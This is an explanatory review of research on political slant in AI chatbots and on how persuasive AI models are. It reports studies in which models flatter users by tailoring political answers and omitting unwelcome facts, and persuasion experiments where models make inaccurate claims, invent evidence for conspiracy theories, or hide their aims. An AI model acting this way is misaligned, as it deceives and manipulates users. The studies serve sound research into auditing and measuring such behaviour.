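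Readers compared two models' answers to the same question and judged their slant. Each model's score is the average of many such judgments. In a simplified, invented example, ten readers compare answers from models A and B on the death penalty. "Slanted left" counts as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "slanted right" as +1. If six readers find A's answer slanted left, three find no slant and one finds it slanted right, A scores (−6 + 0 + 1) ÷ 10, or −0.5. If the counts for B are three, five and two, B scores −0.1. With only ten readers, B's −0.1 could easily be due to chance. The real study had at least 250 judgments for each model on each question, if the judgments were evenly spread, so it could detect much smaller slants. An answer may also look more neutral beside an extreme one, so each model needs to be compared with many others on many questions.

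Both Republicans and Democrats judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. The agreement between the parties is the most important part of the result, because a slant that only Republicans saw could have reflected something about Republicans rather than the answers.

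Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. Averaged over all readers, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This seems inconsistent with the finding that Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, but the two results presumably come from different calculations.

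When asked whether to keep the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning. The slant came partly from which points the answer included, as in the two minimum-wage answers.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Readers, especially Republicans, saw less of a left-wing slant, and Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. Readers considered the neutral answers better and were more likely to trust them. A developer could make this change with a line in the system prompt. But the new answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so part of the improvement may have come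 from a more careful tone, which a model can adopt without changing which argument comes first.

Hall himself pointed out another weakness of relying on readers' perceptions, which is that an accurate answer may seem slanted. If many readers regard a correct statement about climate change as left-wing, a model that makes it will get a left-leaning score, and a developer who trained the model to score zero would be training it to blur the facts. The researchers doubt that this explains their own results, because they chose questions that depend more on values than on facts and because people in both parties saw a slant. They still warn companies and policymakers against using perceived slant as the only criterion.

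### Which models differ, and where

The researchers repeated the survey with the major models available in late summer 2025. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that readers again found every model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, with Grok now the furthest left. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. But Republicans rated right-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did, and Democrats did the same for left-slanted ones.

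Grok's place in this ranking is surprising, since The New York Times had found its answers moving to the right by July of that year. Both results could be right, because the newspaper compared versions of Grok with each other, while the survey compared Grok with what American readers consider neutral. A model can move right and still be left of that point. The two tests also used different questions. Other audits conflict more directly. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one that puts Grok in the left-leaning majority and another in which it was the only right-leaning model out of eight. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok's answers had changed noticeably as the politics of Washington shifted, so a claim about Grok's politics means little without a version and a date.

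The evidence on ChatGPT has changed too. American readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted in early 2025, but in a Swedish study in 2026, its model wrote the most balanced texts of the six models. The two studies used different methods in different countries, so they can't establish whether OpenAI reduced the slant in between. Models change faster than researchers publish, and newer versions of several models in the Swedish study have come out since August.

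What counts as a political lean depends on the country. The models in IssueBench sided with the Democrats in the US, while those in the Swedish and Danish studies were near social democratic parties that are close to the political centre in their countries. An answer in favour of public health insurance could seem left-wing in Ohio but unremarkable in Malmö. The results also vary by issue within a country. In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion but favourably about gender-inclusive language, though both issues divide Americans.

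In foreign affairs, other categories are often more useful than left and right. For *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and asked nine models whether they agreed with them. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians, both in government and in opposition, and to oppose posts by Russia's ruling party.

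The language of the question can also change the answer. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked small downloadable models which side had acted more justifiably. The model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France when asked in English and favoured it when asked in French. But the English result is shaky, because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Five of the seven models became more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, while the other two, including Alibaba's Qwen, became less favourable. With only seven models, this split could be due to chance.

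### Where the lean might come from

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) reported that most commercial models leaned consistently liberal and that the causes remained unclear. The main possible causes are the text that models learn from, the preferences of the people who rate their answers, and training meant to make them truthful or safe. Researchers have tested some of these far more than others, and mostly on small open models because the large companies keep their training data private.

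The evidence on training text is the most detailed. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the documents behind three open models and used language models to classify them. Only about 5% of the documents in the main training collections were politically engaged, but among these there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The researchers then compared the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. The models usually leaned most strongly on the same issues as the documents, with an average correlation of 0.88.

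This correlation is consistent with the idea that models absorb the politics of their training text, but doesn't prove it. It rests on eight issues, and something else about the models or the documents could produce the match. A proper test would train the same model on a different mix of text and see whether its answers changed. Earlier researchers did something similar by further training existing models on selected political material, and Ceron and colleagues report that this changed the models' leaning slightly. Training text can therefore shift a model's leaning, but we can't tell from this how much of the lean in ChatGPT or Claude comes from it.

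Later training seems to strengthen the lean. For *OLMo 3*, the one model whose data Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage, the examples used to train it as an assistant contained less political content than the original text, but that content was more one-sided, with more than six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The model leaned the same way before and after this stage. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that all 18 models it tested preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump in a simulated vote for the last US presidential race, and that the preference was stronger in versions trained as assistants than in their base versions.

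Bladon and Bent go further and attribute the bias almost entirely to this later training. Of their seven base models, six were close to neutral between countries. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction expected from their maker's home country, with the Western models moving against China and most of the Chinese ones towards it. Qwen went from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to one. These results concern bias between countries, though, and a model could learn left–right bias at a different stage. The paper's title attributes the bias to "the humans", but the experiment compares models before and after the whole of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of the raters' preferences from that of the company's guidelines or its choice of examples. A base model might also have a bias that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

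Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, came closer to isolating one cause. They studied reward models, which score a model's answers during preference training. Reward models they trained on collections of true and false statements tended to favour left-leaning positions. Existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, showed a similar bias, and larger ones showed more of it. A developer who wanted only a truthful assistant could therefore end up with a left-leaning one. The cause might be something in those particular collections, or an association between truth and left-leaning claims that the models had already learned from their training text. The experiment tested reward models, not finished assistants, where other training could cancel the effect or add to it.

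The case that safety training causes the political lean is mostly inference. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model might write in favour of same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. Sakhawat and colleagues found that commercial models scored higher on cultural progressivism than downloadable ones, at 4.5 against 2.6 on the SapplyValues scale, and they consider the companies' safety-oriented training a plausible reason. But commercial models also differ from downloadable ones in size, data and raters. A developer could settle this by training two copies of a model, one with its safety examples and one without, and auditing both the same way. Outsiders can't run that test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

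## How much of the measured lean comes from the test?

Models are prone to sycophancy, adapting their answers to what they infer the user believes or wants to hear. Auditors usually question a model without saying who they are, and have tended to treat this as neutral, but the model may still adapt its answers to what it infers about them. Some of the left-wing lean that audits keep finding could therefore be a response to the audit.

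Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this by keeping the questions fixed and changing only what the asker said about themselves. They gave the Political Compass, a shorter quiz from Pew, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the survey questions, they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. They collected 30,990 responses from the models.

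All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions when the questions had no introduction. The researchers then added an introductory sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," to each of the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most.

| How the asker introduced themselves | Answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans (range across six models) |
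|---|---|
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half when the asker said they were a conservative Republican. The sixth, GPT-4o, stayed on the left, but its lean shrank by about half. The models gave much the same answers to an asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI models as to one who gave no introduction.

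Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a bare survey question implies a certain kind of asker. They asked the models the 30 most partisan questions again and had them name the option the asker wanted to hear before giving their own answer. When the asker wasn't introduced, the models named the option Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. The Democratic share was 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When asked who was probably asking, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their descriptions, and usually gave the survey format as the clue.

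### How far is an answer from a party?

The researchers judged whether an answer was "closer to Democrats" by measuring its distance from the whole party's answers. They used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. Suppose a survey question is about raising taxes on the wealthy and a model's answer is "somewhat support". The party figures below are invented. Each column shows the share who chose that option or one to its left.

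| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Democrats | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Republicans | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 |

The gaps between the model and the Democrats are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.75. (The last column is 1 for everyone.) Dividing by three, the largest possible total with four options, gives a distance of 0.25. The gaps between the model and the Republicans are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.40, which give a distance of 0.40. This answer therefore counts as closer to Democrats.

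If the asker is a conservative Republican and the model moves one step, to "somewhat oppose", its distance from Republicans falls from 0.40 to 0.27. If the asker is a progressive Democrat and the model moves one step the other way, to "strongly support", its distance from Democrats stays at exactly 0.25, because these Democrats are divided over how strongly to support the tax. The two steps are the same size, but only the step to the right brings the model closer to the asker's party.

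### Adaptation, a ceiling or role-play

This matters for the study's most striking comparison, a rightward shift about eight times the leftward one. On average, the conservative introduction brought the models 0.081 closer to Republicans, and the progressive one brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats. When the researchers ran the questions four times, the leftward shift averaged about zero, so the exact ratio means little.

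The models also had less room to move left. If 70–77% of answers are already closer to Democrats, that share can rise by at most 30 points but can fall by at least 70. Going by the middle of each range, each introduction moved the share by about three-fifths of the room available in its direction.

Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a ceiling fits their data, but they also see a sign of adaptation in how far each model moved. The models furthest to the left by default shifted furthest to the right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six models. They argue that a model with a firm ideology should have resisted this shift. But the same correlation would appear if each model had a real lean and also played a conservative when the introduction seemed to call for one. All six would end up in roughly the same place, so those that started furthest left would have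 moved the most.

A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative Republican's view, although most people would take it as a statement about the asker. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, avoided this ambiguity by giving 13 models a political profile of the user and asking for a short commentary on a news item. All 13 shifted towards the politics associated with the profile. The two most changeable models moved by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left on a scale from −10 to +10, which is much less lopsided than eight to one.

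Fu and colleagues also assigned five of the models a political character of their own. This changed the models' political positions, but had almost no effect on how far a user's profile or opinion shifted them. Role-play and adaptation to the user therefore seem to be separate effects that add together. Törnberg and Schimmel's introduction could have triggered either one, and we can't tell from their design how much each contributed.

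Their evidence about what the asker wants to hear could also be explained another way. A model that treats the Democratic option as correct might pick it as what the asker wants to hear because people usually want correct answers. And when the models rated the default asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle.

The strongest evidence for a real lean comes from askers with no obvious politics. Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, these introductions moved the models' average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican. The lean also appears outside surveys. In IssueBench, the models' blog posts and essays aligned with Democrats' views on most issues,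 and American readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw a left-wing slant in written answers. The audits probably have the direction right, but their scores apply to askers who reveal nothing about their politics.

### Forced choices and free answers

The forced choice in most questionnaires may distort the scores too. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier papers using the Political Compass had instructed the model to choose one of the quiz's options. When Röttger's team left that instruction out, every model they tested often failed to choose an option, and neither version of GPT-4 ever chose one. In a sample of 100 answers that didn't fit the quiz, about 63% gave arguments for both sides and 6% were refusals.

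They then had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write opinion pieces and blog posts about the same 62 statements, telling them to take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, a model that had mostly agreed in the quiz mostly disagreed in writing, and the reverse never happened. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right, so the quiz had probably exaggerated how far left these two models were on economics. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

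Both models date from 2023, but newer models also give different results in the two formats. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer downloadable models both ways, and the results fell on the same side of an issue in only 71% of matched comparisons. Forced choice doesn't always exaggerate a model's views. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites one study in which models' choices looked almost random after a correction for the order and labelling of the options, and another in which cultural differences grew stronger when models could answer freely.

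The mix of statements on the Political Compass probably doesn't cause the left-wing scores. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements that a right-winger would agree with and 20 that a left-winger would. A model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six models political questions written by researchers and told them to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The shares below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gab, a right-wing social network, offers the model Arya.

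| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (ChatGPT) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's one right-only answer was 3% of its total, so the Post must have asked about 30 questions. Grok's seven-point tilt to the left therefore amounts to two answers. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini the most balanced of the six. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer, while Grok gave only the left's side on some questions and only the right's on others, so someone who asked Grok a single question would usually get one side.

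Critics objected to the 30-word limit. Hardly anyone asks for a political answer that short, and a model may drop one side's case to fit. One critic reran the test on GPT-5.5, and the share of left-only answers fell from about 80% to 62% without the limit, and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions about length and style. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to what ChatGPT's users normally read.

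The length limit can explain only part of the result, because all six models had the same limit and Gemini still included both sides almost every time. The limit may force a model to leave out one side, but it doesn't determine which, and GPT-5.5 gave only the left's argument about 24 times and only the right's once. The Post's test is reasonable evidence of the direction of the lean and the differences between models, even though it exaggerates how one-sided an ordinary answer is.

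The Decoder also objects that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many conservatives would also reject conquest, so it's odd to treat opposing it as a sign of left-wing bias. The test has only about 30 questions, so each one like this can add about three percentage points to a model's left-only share.

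The scoring also misses much of the framing. An answer counts as "both" if it mentions both sides, however unequally it treats them, so the pay-first and jobs-first answers on the minimum wage would each count as balanced.

### Answers that differ by user

Few users state their party before asking a question, but their wording can suggest it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models about contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They worded each question twice, once in each side's preferred terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The seven downloadable models switched sides between the two wordings in 16.9% of pairs, and the three commercial models did so in 4.2%. GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the commercial models' switches. It switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so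 in less than 1%.

The researchers use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stance towards the politics that the user's message suggests. Assumptions built into a question shifted answers more than single terms did. For instance, questions about immigration produced different answers when they first mentioned pressure on public services than when they first mentioned economic growth. The average gap between opposing versions was 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terms alone. Part of that gap may reflect agreement with the assumption rather than a change of view on policy.

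When the user's ideology was stated outright, the gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. In response to terms and assumptions, the models moved further to the liberal side (0.74 points) than to the conservative side (0.23), unlike in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. Models therefore don't always give way mainly to conservatives.

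If an assistant gave everyone the same slant, a single audit could reveal it, and the developer could try to correct it. A sycophantic assistant might instead lead with pay when a union organiser asks about the minimum wage, and with jobs when a shop owner asks. On average, its answers could look neutral, even though each user read one that suited what they already thought. Removing the assistant's default lean would not stop it from adapting its answers in this way.

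Some adaptation is useful. A farmer who asks about a carbon tax probably wants to know what it would do to farms. Adaptation becomes a problem when the assistant leaves out facts that the user might not welcome. When the model had no information about the user, AI judges in the experiment by Fu and colleagues flagged 9% of answers for omitting one side's facts or arguments. They flagged 20% when the model had a political profile of the user and 28% when the user had stated an opinion. Users who have just stated an opinion may suspect that the assistant is agreeing with them, but they have less reason to suspect it when they have expressed no view and the assistant is drawing on a profile.

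### What a sound audit needs

A sound audit would start from requests people actually make, but outsiders have trouble finding out what those are. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* argues that companies should publish transparency reports for this reason. Röttger and colleagues partly addressed this problem in IssueBench by drawing on five collections of recorded conversations, though the people who took part may not be typical users.

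The audit would also need to vary the askers, with some stating their politics, some only hinting at them through their wording, and some revealing nothing. Fu and colleagues found that the models most affected by a user's profile tended to be the least affected by a stated opinion, so an auditor who tested only opinions would pass some models that adapt heavily to profiles. The conversations should also last several turns. Fu's team, Macmillan-Scott's team, and Törnberg and Schimmel all scored single replies, but real users push back, and Fu and colleagues expect models to give in more in longer exchanges.

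Auditors should repeat each conversation and reword each question, because a single answer can mislead. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, most of them international, using five ways of prompting. The model kept the same stance throughout in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language of the question was the most effective way to change the answer.

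Finally, auditors need to declare their baseline, or what they count as no slant. It could be the midpoint between two parties' voters, equal space for each side, or agreement with the evidence, and the same answer could be neutral by one baseline and slanted by another. Developers who test their own models face the same choice. A baseline drawn from public opinion also needs a date. Törnberg and Schimmel compared models tested in April 2026 with surveys from 2017 to 2021, and the parties' voters may have changed their minds since.

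An audit like this would be affordable. Covering 50 issues with three kinds of asker, and running each three-turn conversation ten times, would take 4,500 replies per model, slightly fewer than Törnberg and Schimmel collected. The auditors would publish a score for each kind of asker. The same model might score slightly left of centre for someone who reveals nothing, further left for the union organiser, and to the right for the shop owner.

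## How far can an assistant told to persuade move people?

Most experiments on AI persuasion test overt persuasion, in which researchers give a model one side of one issue to argue and pay participants to talk with it. These conditions favour persuasion, so the results show how far an assistant can move people when told to persuade them, not how far its default answers move them.

### Conversations about candidates

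Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Each person then chatted with an AI model randomly assigned to promote one of the candidates, and rated their preference again. The chats lasted three rounds of messages (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

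The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts the first effect at roughly four times that of campaign advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effect on any one person is still small. A Trump voter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale remains a Trump voter, so such a shift changes votes mainly among people near the middle. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

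The same design moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118). The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. One likely reason is that Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, but few had thought much about psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade.

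### What makes a model more persuasive

Lin's paper appeared in *Nature* in December 2025, at the same time as a much larger British study in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In that study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from adults who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They measured agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared the results with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved agreement by 11.8 percentage points.

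Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the method that worked best, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model chose the one it predicted would persuade most. GPT-4o also became 3.5 percentage points more persuasive between its August 2024 and March 2025 versions, which are about the same size. By comparison, the researchers would expect a gain of only 1.6 points from ten times the computing power. OpenAI presumably didn't design the update to change people's minds about British policy, so a developer can make its assistant more persuasive by accident.

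The wording of the instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. The team tested eight sets of instructions, including ones based on storytelling and on appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive set told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Giving the model personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

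The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. With the facts-and-evidence instructions, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 pp, or 26.1 pp among those who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Rand attributes the inaccuracy to models eventually running out of accurate evidence when asked for ever more of it. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model the team told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

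### Debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared six AI models with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it in November. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with a partner, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was human. The debaters had chosen the policies they could argue best. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

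| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 pp |
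| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 pp |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

The AI's one large advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. Under those limits it argued about as well as a very good debater, so its lead came from being able to say five times as much.

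Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the team recontacted 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. In the *Science* study, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so most of the loss probably comes in the first few weeks. But a shift that people still report months later is unlikely to have been mere politeness towards the researchers.

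The AI also raised more money than canvassers when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It added 21 pence to the average donation and the canvassers added 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Changing opinions and prompting action may call for different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that AI conversations increased signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no correlation between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour.

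### Differences between developers' models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college fees for immigrants without legal status. On immigration, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, and the AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

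These figures look bigger than the British ones partly because Chen and colleagues measured the share of people on the model's side. Someone who moves from "neither" to "somewhat agree" adds a whole person to that share, though the same step might be worth only 25 points on a 100-point scale.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Grok 4 again alongside three newer models, and each model argued against the participant's existing view. Half the conversations used plain instructions to persuade, and half used the facts-and-evidence instructions from the *Science* study.

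| Model | Plain instructions | Facts and evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | 18.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | 14.7 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | 11.8 pp |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least. Grok's last place looks fairly secure, but Claude's lead depends on averaging the two sets of instructions. A campaign would choose whichever set worked best for its model, and by that measure Claude and GPT-5 are level. The effects also varied a good deal between issues and sides, so the smaller gaps in the table could be noise.

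All four models had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. The people who heard those arguments initially opposed the policy and may have been easier to move, so the larger effects don't show that the models argue the liberal position better.

### Is it the amount of information?

The leading explanation for these results is that an assistant persuades by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly. In the *Science* study, each additional checkable claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion. In the contest with debaters, slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Lin's team found that their models became much less persuasive when not allowed to use facts.

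However, slowing the AI changed its pace and length as well as its claims. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to isolating the cause by removing one element at a time from conversations about conspiracy theories that participants believed. The full version lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A version that used stories and empathy, without evidence or reasoned argument, lowered it by only 3.8. Telling the model to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate.

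Halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference either, but the volume of claims could still matter. Claims fell only from 26 to 18 per conversation. In the contest with debaters, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so a cut of that size would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. The conspiracy experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points.

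Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. Instructions to use facts and evidence gave no overall advantage in either experiment and nearly halved GPT-5's effect, so asking for more facts doesn't help every model. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those that suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative, were the most persuasive. These last two findings are correlations, and a model may suggest action to people it has already persuaded.

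It's also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. A dozen facts about jobs could also persuade partly by making jobs weigh more in the listener's overall judgement.

### Do true claims have an advantage?

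If making more claims persuades people, it matters whether those claims have to be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. With standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The difference in size could be due to chance, although arguing against the theory produced more very large changes in belief.

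Participants were poor judges of what they were reading. They rated the case for the conspiracy as the better argued of the two. In the contest with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of those arguments on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. Part of the drop in effect came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A model can therefore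 mislead people with statements that would mostly pass a fact-check.

How readily a model does this depends on its developer. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always argued for the theory when told to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

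### What carries over to default answers

Default answers also supply information, which can change minds even when the assistant isn't trying to persuade. The model that Costello, Pennycook and Rand told only to inform was as effective as the one they told to persuade. A long conversation isn't necessary either. In the *Science* study, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 percentage points, about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation, and a single tailored message about a conspiracy theory kept an estimated 79% of the effect.

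Assistants answering ordinary questions don't have these one-sided instructions. Even the model told to inform was giving evidence against a conspiracy theory, where most of the evidence points one way. An ordinary answer on the minimum wage would include claims for both sides, and its effect would presumably depend on the imbalance. Suppose it made six claims for a higher minimum and four against. If opposing claims cancel out, the two extra claims would move agreement by 0.6 pp, at 0.30 pp per claim. This estimate is rough, because none of these experiments tested whether claims cancel, and emphasis could matter as well as number.

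Participants had also agreed to spend time on politics. In the contest with debaters, half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, and few people outside a paid survey would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question has chosen the subject, but may stop reading after two lines.

A default answer might have one advantage over deliberate persuasion, because it gives readers no reason to be on guard. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved them 12.6 points, and labeling it as AI made no difference. When a notice also revealed its aim and its instructions, including one to hide that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A plainer warning had little effect in the conspiracy experiments, so the concealment may have put people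 off. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT also persuades less well when people think it is politically biased. Users who see an assistant as neutral would therefore discount its answers less.

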